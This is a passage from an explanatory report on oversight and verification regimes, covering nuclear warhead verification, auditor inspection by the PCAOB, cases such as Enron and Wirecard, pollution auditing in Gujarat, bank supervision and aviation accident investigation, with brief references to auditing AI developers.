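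Cryptographers have also worked on tracking warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that each country keep a coded record of every warhead throughout its life and prove that the totals comply with a treaty, without revealing the details. The record would be hard to change later, but inspectors would still need to check that it described a real object.

### Physics, trust and politics

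American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all built devices that check attributes, and AVNG worked on real plutonium, so physics has not been the main obstacle to this method. Physics may still be an obstacle to the zero-knowledge method, which nobody has publicly tried on a warhead.

Trusting the equipment is a harder problem. Britain and Norway had every reason to cooperate and spent years designing a device together, but did not consider it ready for use. The United States and Russia would each have to assume that the other was trying to cheat.

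Politics did the most direct damage, ending the Trilateral Initiative while the engineers were making progress and leaving them since then without a treaty to design for. Norway and the United Kingdom found that a device built for no particular agreement may not suit the one governments eventually sign, for example because it takes too long to set up or is unsafe near explosives. Engineers therefore can't finish the device without a treaty, but governments have less reason to negotiate limits on warheads while there is no device they trust.

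Even New START's simpler methods are no longer in use. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

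The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This is a much smaller step than letting one another's inspectors measure a warhead.

### What a field trial would have to show

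A convincing trial would need real warheads or their nuclear components, and inspectors from a country that does not trust the host. The inspectors would choose the reference warhead from a deployed missile and help guard it on the way to the test site. Princeton University (2016) listed this among the questions the experiment with the cubes had left open, along with how to protect the preloaded detectors and whether it is safe to fire neutrons at a warhead in a weapons plant.

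Both sides should then try to cheat. One team, knowing exactly how the equipment worked, would build the best fakes it could, and another would try to reconstruct the warhead's design from everything the inspectors had seen. The second team should also get the results of tests that went wrong, such as those with a misaligned container or a faulty neutron source, because these are the most likely to reveal secret information. If the host will not allow such a test with a secret design, it could use an object that is safe to reveal.

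The trial would also have to show how often genuine warheads fail the test. With 500 warheads and a false alarm rate of 1%, the inspectors would expect about five failures even if the host is honest. A second independent test of each warhead that failed would clear nearly all of them, if the two governments had agreed on this procedure beforehand.

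## What keeps financial auditors honest when their evidence stays private?

Investors have to rely on an auditor to check whether a company's accounts are true, because no device can do it. The auditor examines the evidence in private and is paid by the company. Auditors have missed some very large frauds, and governments have responded mainly by sending inspectors to check the auditors' work. The United States has done this for more than 20 years, long enough for researchers to measure whether it helps.

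### From a company's claims to a signed opinion

A company's managers prepare its accounts. In doing so they claim, among other things, that its assets exist, that they have listed all its debts and that they have valued both properly. An audit then goes roughly like this:

1. The auditors decide how large an error would matter to investors. This threshold is called materiality, and a common rule of thumb is 5% of profit before tax. For a company that reports a profit of $100 million, it would be $5 million.
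2. They look for the places where a serious error or fraud is most likely, such as sales recorded just before the end of the year. They also test the company's controls, for example a rule that two people must approve each payment.
3. They check a sample of entries against contracts, delivery records, letters from banks and other evidence.
4. They record what they tested and concluded in their working papers, and a partner from outside the team reviews the most important judgements.
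5. They ask the managers to correct any errors, then sign an opinion that the company publishes with its accounts.

Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $200 million, but $5 million of this is invented. The auditors can pick dollars at random from the total and examine the invoice that each dollar belongs to, which makes them more likely to pick large invoices. Each pick has a 2.5% chance of being an invented dollar, so 120 picks have about a 5% chance (0.975^120) of missing them all. Auditors usually test fewer items if they also have evidence from the company's controls. But examining a false invoice exposes the fraud only if the auditor can tell that the documents behind it are forged. Sampling the recorded invoices also cannot find a debt that the company has left off its books, much as nuclear inspectors cannot find a secret plant by weighing declared uranium.

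The published opinion gives "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The wording is standard, so readers can quickly spot any departure. An auditor can give a qualified opinion for a limited problem, give an adverse one if the accounts as a whole are misleading, or decline to give one if there is too little evidence. Investors in American listed companies rarely see any of these, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not normally accept them. Auditors and managers therefore settle most disagreements in private, and the opinion looks much the same whether the auditor agreed readily or after a long argument. Since 2019 auditors of large listed companies have also had to describe their most difficult judgements, which gives readers a little more information.

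A clean opinion does not mean that a company is well run or that its shares are worth buying. But auditors must add a warning, known as a going concern opinion, if they seriously doubt that the company can survive for about another year. Their working papers stay private, although regulators and courts can demand them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts off its books by using partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest audit firms. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron because its accounting was so aggressive. They noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it as a client. Investors knew nothing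 of the partners' doubts. In November Enron cut almost $600 million from its past profits, and in December it went bankrupt.

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

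Before Enron, large American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and passed it around the time Enron collapsed. Congress replaced this system in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act made auditors answer to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers, and stopped them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, though the firm can stay.

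The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so audit firms cannot threaten to take their business elsewhere. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

### What the board publishes and what it keeps private

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. For its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They chose 48 because of their risks, 12 at random and 4 to examine particular topics. Three of the 64 had serious deficiencies, meaning Deloitte did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.

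Readers can learn what went wrong but not which company was involved. One of the three clients appears only as "Issuer A", a seller of consumer staples. Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that some of Issuer A's business units used to record revenue, and had checked too small a sample of another unit's sales. A deficiency like this does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to its managers or books.

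The board puts its criticisms of the firm's audit quality control in a second part of the report. By law it must keep these criticisms private unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, since improving spares them public embarrassment. It also keeps investors unaware of the problems for at least a year, and sometimes much longer. The board completed a report on Deloitte in May 2008 but did not publish its criticisms of the firm's quality control until October 2011.

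The list of audits that inspectors plan to review must also stay secret. In 2015 KPMG, which had been getting poor inspection results, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans along. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later leaked the lists for 2016 and 2017. Auditors had 45 days after signing an opinion to finish assembling their papers, and KPMG partners used that time to improve the files they knew inspectors would read. The scheme ended after a KPMG partner reported it in 2017. KPMG dismissed those involved and in 2019 paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one about staff cheating in training exams. KPMG could not have cheated in this way if auditors had been required to finalize their papers before the board chose its sample.

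### Better audits or softer inspections?

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at each of the six largest firms. The first four are known as the Big Four.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
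| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these figures don't estimate how many of a firm's audits are bad. Randomly chosen audits are more informative, but there are few of them. In 2024 and 2025 the board found no serious deficiency in the 24 Deloitte audits it chose at random. Even if 12% of Deloitte's audits had been seriously deficient, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding none in 24.

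The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he puts the probability of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000, which suggests that either the firms or the inspections changed.

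Kramer is suspicious of the inspections. The SEC under President Trump has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. A firm can challenge a draft finding before the board, and then ask the SEC to review it, without the public knowing. In 2025 all four reports had the same date, but in 2026 their dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, and EY's was the last. EY's rate had fallen the most, and the board's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer admits that this is speculation and that there may be a harmless explanation, which the law might prevent the board from giving.

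Some of the improvement is probably real. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came from investing $1 billion in technology and staff. The board's previous acting chair announced better preliminary results for 2025 before the new chairman took office. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's combined rate in 2020 as 12%, so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to the results since 2022. But outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is real, because the drafts, the firms' objections and any changes to the findings are confidential. Kramer suggests that directors ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, which the firms are free to tell them, and that Congress demand the same information.

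The board survived a 2025 attempt to abolish it, but it is weaker than it was. The House of Representatives passed a provision to abolish it, and the Senate removed that provision. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms must have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board also planned to close the office that represents investors. In *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the chairman promises to get "back to the basics" of rigorous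 audits. The $350 million budget, which still needs the SEC's approval, is down from about $400 million in 2025.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, was one of the 30 companies in the country's main share index. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency a week after its auditor, EY, refused to sign the accounts for 2019.

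EY gave Wirecard clean audit opinions for about a decade. Auditors normally confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank directly, but for several years EY accepted documents from Wirecard and from a trustee in Singapore who supposedly held the money. Checking more of these documents would not have helped, because they came from people who were part of the fraud or whom EY had no good reason to trust. Checkers in other fields should likewise get their most important evidence from someone the inspected party does not control.

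Outsiders had been suspicious of Wirecard for years. In early 2019, the *Financial Times* published detailed allegations from a whistleblower. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. EY's clean audit opinions made the journalists easier to dismiss. A confidential audit can therefore do harm if officials treat the auditor's opinion as stronger evidence than documents anyone can examine.

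After the collapse, the German parliament appointed an investigator to examine EY's work. The investigator's report criticised the audits, but parliament had to keep it secret until the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published it in November 2021. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and certain other important German companies.

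### Access to audit papers in China

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. For many years China refused to let inspectors see its audit firms' working papers, arguing that the papers might contain state secrets and that foreign inspections would infringe its sovereignty. Investors could buy shares in large Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, whose audits the PCAOB could not check.

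In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened this to two years. In August 2022 China signed an agreement with the PCAOB to allow inspections. PCAOB inspectors travelled to Hong Kong that autumn and chose which audits to examine. The Chinese authorities could not remove anything from the audit papers, though inspectors could only view some personal data on site. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access.

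The first inspections covered eight audits by the Chinese arm of KPMG and the Hong Kong arm of PwC, seven of which had serious deficiencies. The sample was too small to compare with American firms, but it gave little reason to think the auditors had done well without inspections. Years of negotiation had achieved little until China's companies faced losing access to American investors. The agreement shows that a government can let foreign inspectors read papers it considers sensitive when refusing would do enough financial harm to its companies.

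### Do inspections improve audits?

Some places, including China, kept out inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), while others let them in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used this difference to compare the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often gave going concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in companies' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of adjusting profits to look better. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began.

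The comparison is a good one because the auditors did not choose whether their government would cooperate with inspectors. Countries that refuse inspectors may still differ from the others in ways that changed over the same years. But Lamoreaux found the effect both in places with their own audit regulator and in places without one, so local reforms are less likely to explain it.

The benefits also seem to spread to audits that the board does not inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, apparently because a firm that has to improve its methods for one client also uses them for others.

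Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after inspections began. A company's share price normally rises when it announces higher profits than analysts expected, and it should rise more if investors trust the figure. The researchers therefore compared the surprise in each announcement with the change in the share price over three days.

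The board had introduced inspections in stages, starting with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003. It began full yearly inspections of large firms in 2004 and took three years to reach all the small American ones. Gipper and colleagues compared clients of large American firms with foreign companies that were also listed in the United States but whose auditors the board was not yet inspecting. Share prices of the American firms' clients became almost 20% more responsive to profit surprises, so a surprise that would previously have moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. They also found an increase among clients of small firms, by comparing those whose auditors were inspected early with those whose auditors were inspected later.

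Several other things changed after Enron, so the researchers tested other explanations for the increase. It was no larger among Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors. It was larger among companies exempt from another important Sarbanes–Oxley Act requirement, that auditors check a company's internal controls. These tests make inspections the most likely cause. However, the study measured what investors believed, and investors can be wrong, as they were about Enron. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory positions at the board, though the board did not pay for the study.

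*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* lists reasons why inspections might fail. Inspectors do not choose most of the audits they review at random, so a firm can fix the problems they find without improving the rest of its work. Stricter audits also cost more and lead to more bad news for clients, who may then look for another auditor. The findings of Fung and colleagues partly address the first objection. The second arises because clients hire their own auditors, which inspections do not change.

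### An experiment with pollution auditors

Researchers have tested a change in who hires and pays auditors, though in a different field. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that may cause heavy pollution have to hire a private auditor to measure it three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try a different system on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years. It had four parts:

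- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeated ones earned more.

The remaining factories kept the old system, under which they paid about $480 per audit on average. This was less than it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. Toward the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked a sample of these factories without telling the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of the factories as above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were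 just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to around 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when someone other than the factory assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new system also polluted less. The dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, cut their pollution the most.

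The experiment gives unusually strong evidence because the researchers assigned factories at random and could compare each report with a second measurement. But they introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee is no use if a factory can still safely bribe the auditor, and rechecking gives auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if being known as lenient brings them more work.

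Smoke measurements are also easier to recheck than most audit judgements. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, but two accountants may reasonably disagree about what a loan is worth.

### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors have more access than auditors and publish less. Each of the largest American banks has a dedicated team of government examiners who work on it throughout the year, and some have desks in its offices. They can demand almost any document, attend meetings and question staff. They do not depend on the bank's goodwill for access or on its managers for their jobs.

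The examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loan quality, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market prices. They also give it a list of problems to fix. The ratings, the list and most letters between them are confidential supervisory information, which the bank may not publish. Banks can speak more openly to examiners if their answers will not reach competitors. More seriously, depositors who read about a bad rating might all withdraw their money and ruin a bank that had time to recover.

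Secrecy also protects supervisors from criticism. Senator Bill Hagerty (2026) accepts that some confidentiality is useful because examiners see sensitive business information, but he has asked regulators to reform the rules. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information without permission in six circumstances, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). Banks could share it with affiliates and with American service providers that have signed confidentiality agreements, for example, but depositors would still not see it.

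The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gave the public a rare view of the private record. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion.

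The bank's examiners had identified many of its problems before it failed. In November 2021 they told the bank about six weaknesses in how it planned for a sudden loss of deposits, and in 2022 they rated its management less than satisfactory. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. But examiners were slow to lower its ratings, and they did not formally object to how it modelled interest-rate risk until November 2022. In the summer of 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix some of its problems, but it was still unfinished in March 2023.

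The Federal Reserve (2023), which had been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, concluded that its staff had not fully appreciated the dangers and had done too little about those they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, said they "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). He also blamed a change in supervisory policy, as bankregblog highlights in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The Federal Reserve published many of the confidential documents with the review because it considered the case exceptional.

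Better access would have made little difference here, since the examiners already knew enough to act. Publishing the findings in 2021 might have forced the bank to deal with them while it was still healthy, or might have started the run earlier. A deadline like the PCAOB's would have been a reasonable compromise, with the less dangerous findings published if the bank had not fixed them within a year. Investors could have found the bond losses in the bank's published accounts, which KPMG had given a clean opinion two weeks before the bank failed.

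Regulators can also easily raise ratings that outsiders cannot examine, even when the banks are no better. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its rules so that a large bank could count as "well managed" despite a poor mark in one of three areas. Ratings then rose, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. The rule change was public, so readers could take it into account, which they cannot do with any private changes to the PCAOB's findings.

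### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Rechecking audits is the safeguard with the best evidence. It was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and three studies of the PCAOB using different comparisons found benefits from its inspections. The rechecker has to choose the sample unpredictably, as KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists showed, and needs some independence from both the auditors and the politicians who appoint its leaders. Publishing results for each firm may also help. The PCAOB doesn't do this for auditors of brokerage firms, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a deficiency rate of 66% for those audits in 2025. But many of these auditors are small, so secrecy may not be the reason for the high rate.

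There is also good evidence that who pays matters, although no experiment has tested this separately. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Apart from the Gujarat trial, few governments have tried having someone else choose and pay the auditor. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to its independent directors, but the company still pays.

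Rotating auditors has much weaker support. Gujarat already limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same factory and threatened to disqualify dishonest ones, and the reports were still badly wrong. A new auditor who wants to keep clients has the same reason to be lenient as the old one. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to require American companies to change audit firms regularly, but it did not. The European Union has required most listed companies to do so since 2016, normally after ten years. Germany allowed longer periods until the Wirecard scandal. Changing firms can bring in auditors with no past mistakes to hide, which might have helped at Wirecard, but that is only one case.

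Liability is the hardest safeguard to judge. Andersen's collapse showed that lawsuits and prosecution can destroy an audit firm, yet the fear of lawsuits had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts. Since then, four firms have audited most large companies, and if a government destroyed one of them, that firm's clients would have very few alternatives. Audit firms know this, so the most severe penalty is probably no longer a credible threat. Smaller penalties may not be enough either. Until 2021, German law generally limited an auditor's liability for negligence to €4 million for each audit of a listed company, a small fraction of the €1.9 billion that Wirecard had reported and nobody could find.

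## Can an industry learn from failures while protecting its records?

Air accident investigators publish much more of what they find than auditors do, so every airline and manufacturer can learn from an accident. They hold back a few kinds of record, mainly cockpit recordings and witness statements, so that people will keep speaking freely. But final reports come out long after a crash. Regulators also had evidence of the danger before the second Boeing 737 MAX crash and the 2025 collision near Washington, and did not do enough about it.

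### From the first day to the final report

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains Annex 13. Its *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (ICAO, 2016) and a summary by an international pilots' federation, *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (IFALPA, 2026), describe how an investigation should go:

1. The country where the aircraft crashed opens an investigation and appoints someone to lead it, who has a right to the wreckage, the flight recorders and all other relevant material. It also notifies the home countries of the aircraft's registration, airline, designer and manufacturer.
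2. Each of those countries may send a representative and technical advisers. They can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and attend when investigators read the recorders. They must share what they know, and may not reveal what they learn without the consent of the country in charge.
3. If the accident has attracted a lot of attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. It contains established facts and says how the work is going.
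4. The investigators write a draft final report, and the other countries have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators should add any comments they reject to the end of the report.
5. They publish the final report online, if possible within 12 months. It covers the facts, the analysis, the causes and recommendations for preventing another accident. If it is late, they publish a statement on each anniversary about their progress and any safety issues.

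A slow or secretive government can't easily keep a known danger to itself. If it doesn't promptly publish a final report or an interim statement, another participating country can ask its permission to release the safety information, and should release it if there is no reply within 30 days.

Aviation investigations aim only to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. Police and courts may also investigate, but they must do so separately, because a mechanic who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to tell investigators as little as possible. The rule against blame also leads investigators to look for the causes of a person's mistake. If a pilot pulled the wrong lever, they ask why it was easy to confuse with another and whether the airline had trained the pilot properly.

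Annex 13 protects records to different degrees:

| Record | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Cockpit audio and video | Nothing |
| Transcript of the cockpit recording | The parts that matter to the analysis |
| Witness statements and medical records | Only what the analysis needs |
| Flight data, such as speed and height | Whatever the investigators publish; the annex does not protect it |
| Draft final report | Nothing, unless the country in charge agrees |
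| Final report | All of it |

### When someone else wants the records

Suppose a prosecutor wants a mechanic's statement to investigators. Annex 13 first directs the prosecutor to the original source, the mechanic. If that fails, an authority chosen by the country, often a court, weighs the benefit of releasing the statement against the harm to this investigation and future ones, including the risk that witnesses will stop cooperating. ICAO calls this a balancing test. Before releasing the statement for a trial, the authority must also be satisfied that nobody can establish an important disputed fact without it.

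The test covers most records only while the investigators hold them, so a company cannot hide its maintenance files from a court by giving investigators a copy. Cockpit recordings and transcripts are more sensitive, and the test applies to them no matter who holds them. Even if a court decides to hear a recording, the country must keep the audio from the public.

Many countries have not put the protection of cockpit recordings into law. ICAO's audits check whether a country's main aviation legislation prevents their release, and slides on the aviation safety site SKYbrary (2020) put worldwide compliance at about 49%.

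### Cockpit recordings in the United States

In 1988 the crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 joked before take-off about flight attendants' dating habits, "so that we can get it on the recorder". They crashed moments later because they had not set the wing flaps correctly. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline and led Congress to ban the release of cockpit recordings, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

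The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, transcribes each cockpit recording in a soundproofed room. By law it must publish the parts it considers relevant, usually when it opens its docket, a public file of evidence. In a lawsuit, a judge can listen to the recording in private and let the parties hear some of it if they need it for a fair trial.

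A transcript of a cockpit recording loses some information, such as tone of voice, but readers can combine it with the flight data to follow what the crew did and when. They seldom need the audio to learn from the accident.

In May 2026 people used AI to get around the ban. The NTSB was investigating the crash of UPS Flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had killed 15 people. Its investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the cockpit recording. To identify it, they made spectrograms, which show how loud each frequency is at each moment, and published them in the docket. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, pointed out online that someone could probably turn the spectrograms back into sound.

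A program can turn the picture into sound by reading the brightness of each point, generating a tone at the frequency and loudness that point represents, and adding the tones together. The picture does not record exactly how the sound waves line up, so the program has to estimate this, and the result is approximate. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with AI that writes code. He didn't post his result, but others posted theirs.

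The NTSB closed its whole docket system on 21 May, according to *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices*. This cut off public access to evidence from thousands of investigations. By the end of the month the board had reopened most of the dockets, including the one for the UPS crash, but was still reviewing 41. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, asked social media companies to remove the re-created audio. A spokesperson told KION that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture", but researchers had published ways of doing so in the 1980s. AI had made the job quick enough for an amateur. Anyone deciding what to redact now has to consider what later software might recover from the released material.

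Investigators can also lose a recording before they hear it. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Later that year, Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued a safety alert about preserving recordings.

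### Experts who may not speak

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and can't employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others to become parties to an investigation. Each party supplies technical experts, who help gather the facts and learn about the evidence as it comes in. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The NTSB's own staff write the analysis, though the parties can submit suggestions. The parties agree in writing not to release information that the board has not made public, and not to speculate about the cause.

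The arrangement lets manufacturers start fixing a fault months before the final report. But their experts may also steer investigators away from evidence that would cost the company money in court. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned about this conflict of interest in a 1999 study of the NTSB.

The door plug investigation tested the agreement. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing, and that Boeing had no record of the work in which its employees removed them. In March 2024 Homendy told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the people on its door team. Boeing sent the names soon afterwards.

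At a media briefing on 25 June, a Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information and an analysis of the facts. The NTSB objected that Boeing had portrayed the agency's investigation as a search for the individual responsible, when its purpose was to find the probable cause. On 27 June, the NTSB announced its response in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (NTSB, 2024). ABC News (2024) reported that the party agreement Boeing had signed forbade the disclosure and the analysis.

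Boeing remained a party to the investigation, so it still had to help, but it lost access to the information the investigation produced. The NTSB also said it would summon the company to a hearing in August, where Boeing, unlike the other parties, could not question other participants. The board cannot fine a company, according to Newsday, but it referred Boeing's conduct to the Justice Department (Shepardson, 2024, *NTSB sanctions Boeing over release of 737 MAX investigation details*). The referral was more threatening than usual because Boeing was already trying to avoid prosecution over the earlier 737 MAX crashes.

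In its letter to Boeing, the NTSB also complained about a separate case. Boeing's chief engineer had said that a Southwest Airlines jet's "Dutch roll", an unusual rocking motion, had nothing to do with design or manufacturing. The NTSB was still investigating and had not reached that conclusion. Boeing apologised.

The penalty was fairly mild, but it was fast and took away the main benefit of being a party to the investigation. It also created a safety risk, because a manufacturer that can't see the evidence may take longer to fix its aircraft. The inquiry does not seem to have suffered. In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and that the FAA had not made the company correct repeated problems.

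Investigators can enforce silence this way because they have other means of getting evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, whereas METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

### Reports from people who made mistakes

Dangerous mistakes usually do not cause an accident, so investigators hear about them only if someone admits to them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

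The FAA set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it.

NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for more detail. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name, keep no copy, and remove other identifying details, such as the airline and exact date. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also put many of the anonymous reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

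People who file reports also get limited immunity. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot is not eligible if the FAA has found them in violation in the past five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so nobody can use the system to hide a serious offence.

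The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but it does not show how common each problem is. If reports of a confusing runway double, the runway may have become more dangerous, or pilots may have been talking about it.

Since 2007 many American airlines have shared automatically recorded flight data and employees' safety reports through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare itself with the industry average, for example on how often its pilots approach a runway too fast, but cannot see a named rival's figures. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish airlines. Analysts can find a hazard that affects several airlines even if each has seen it only a few times.

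### Private ratings for nuclear plants

Owners of American nuclear power plants share even more with one another and less with the public. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each site. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

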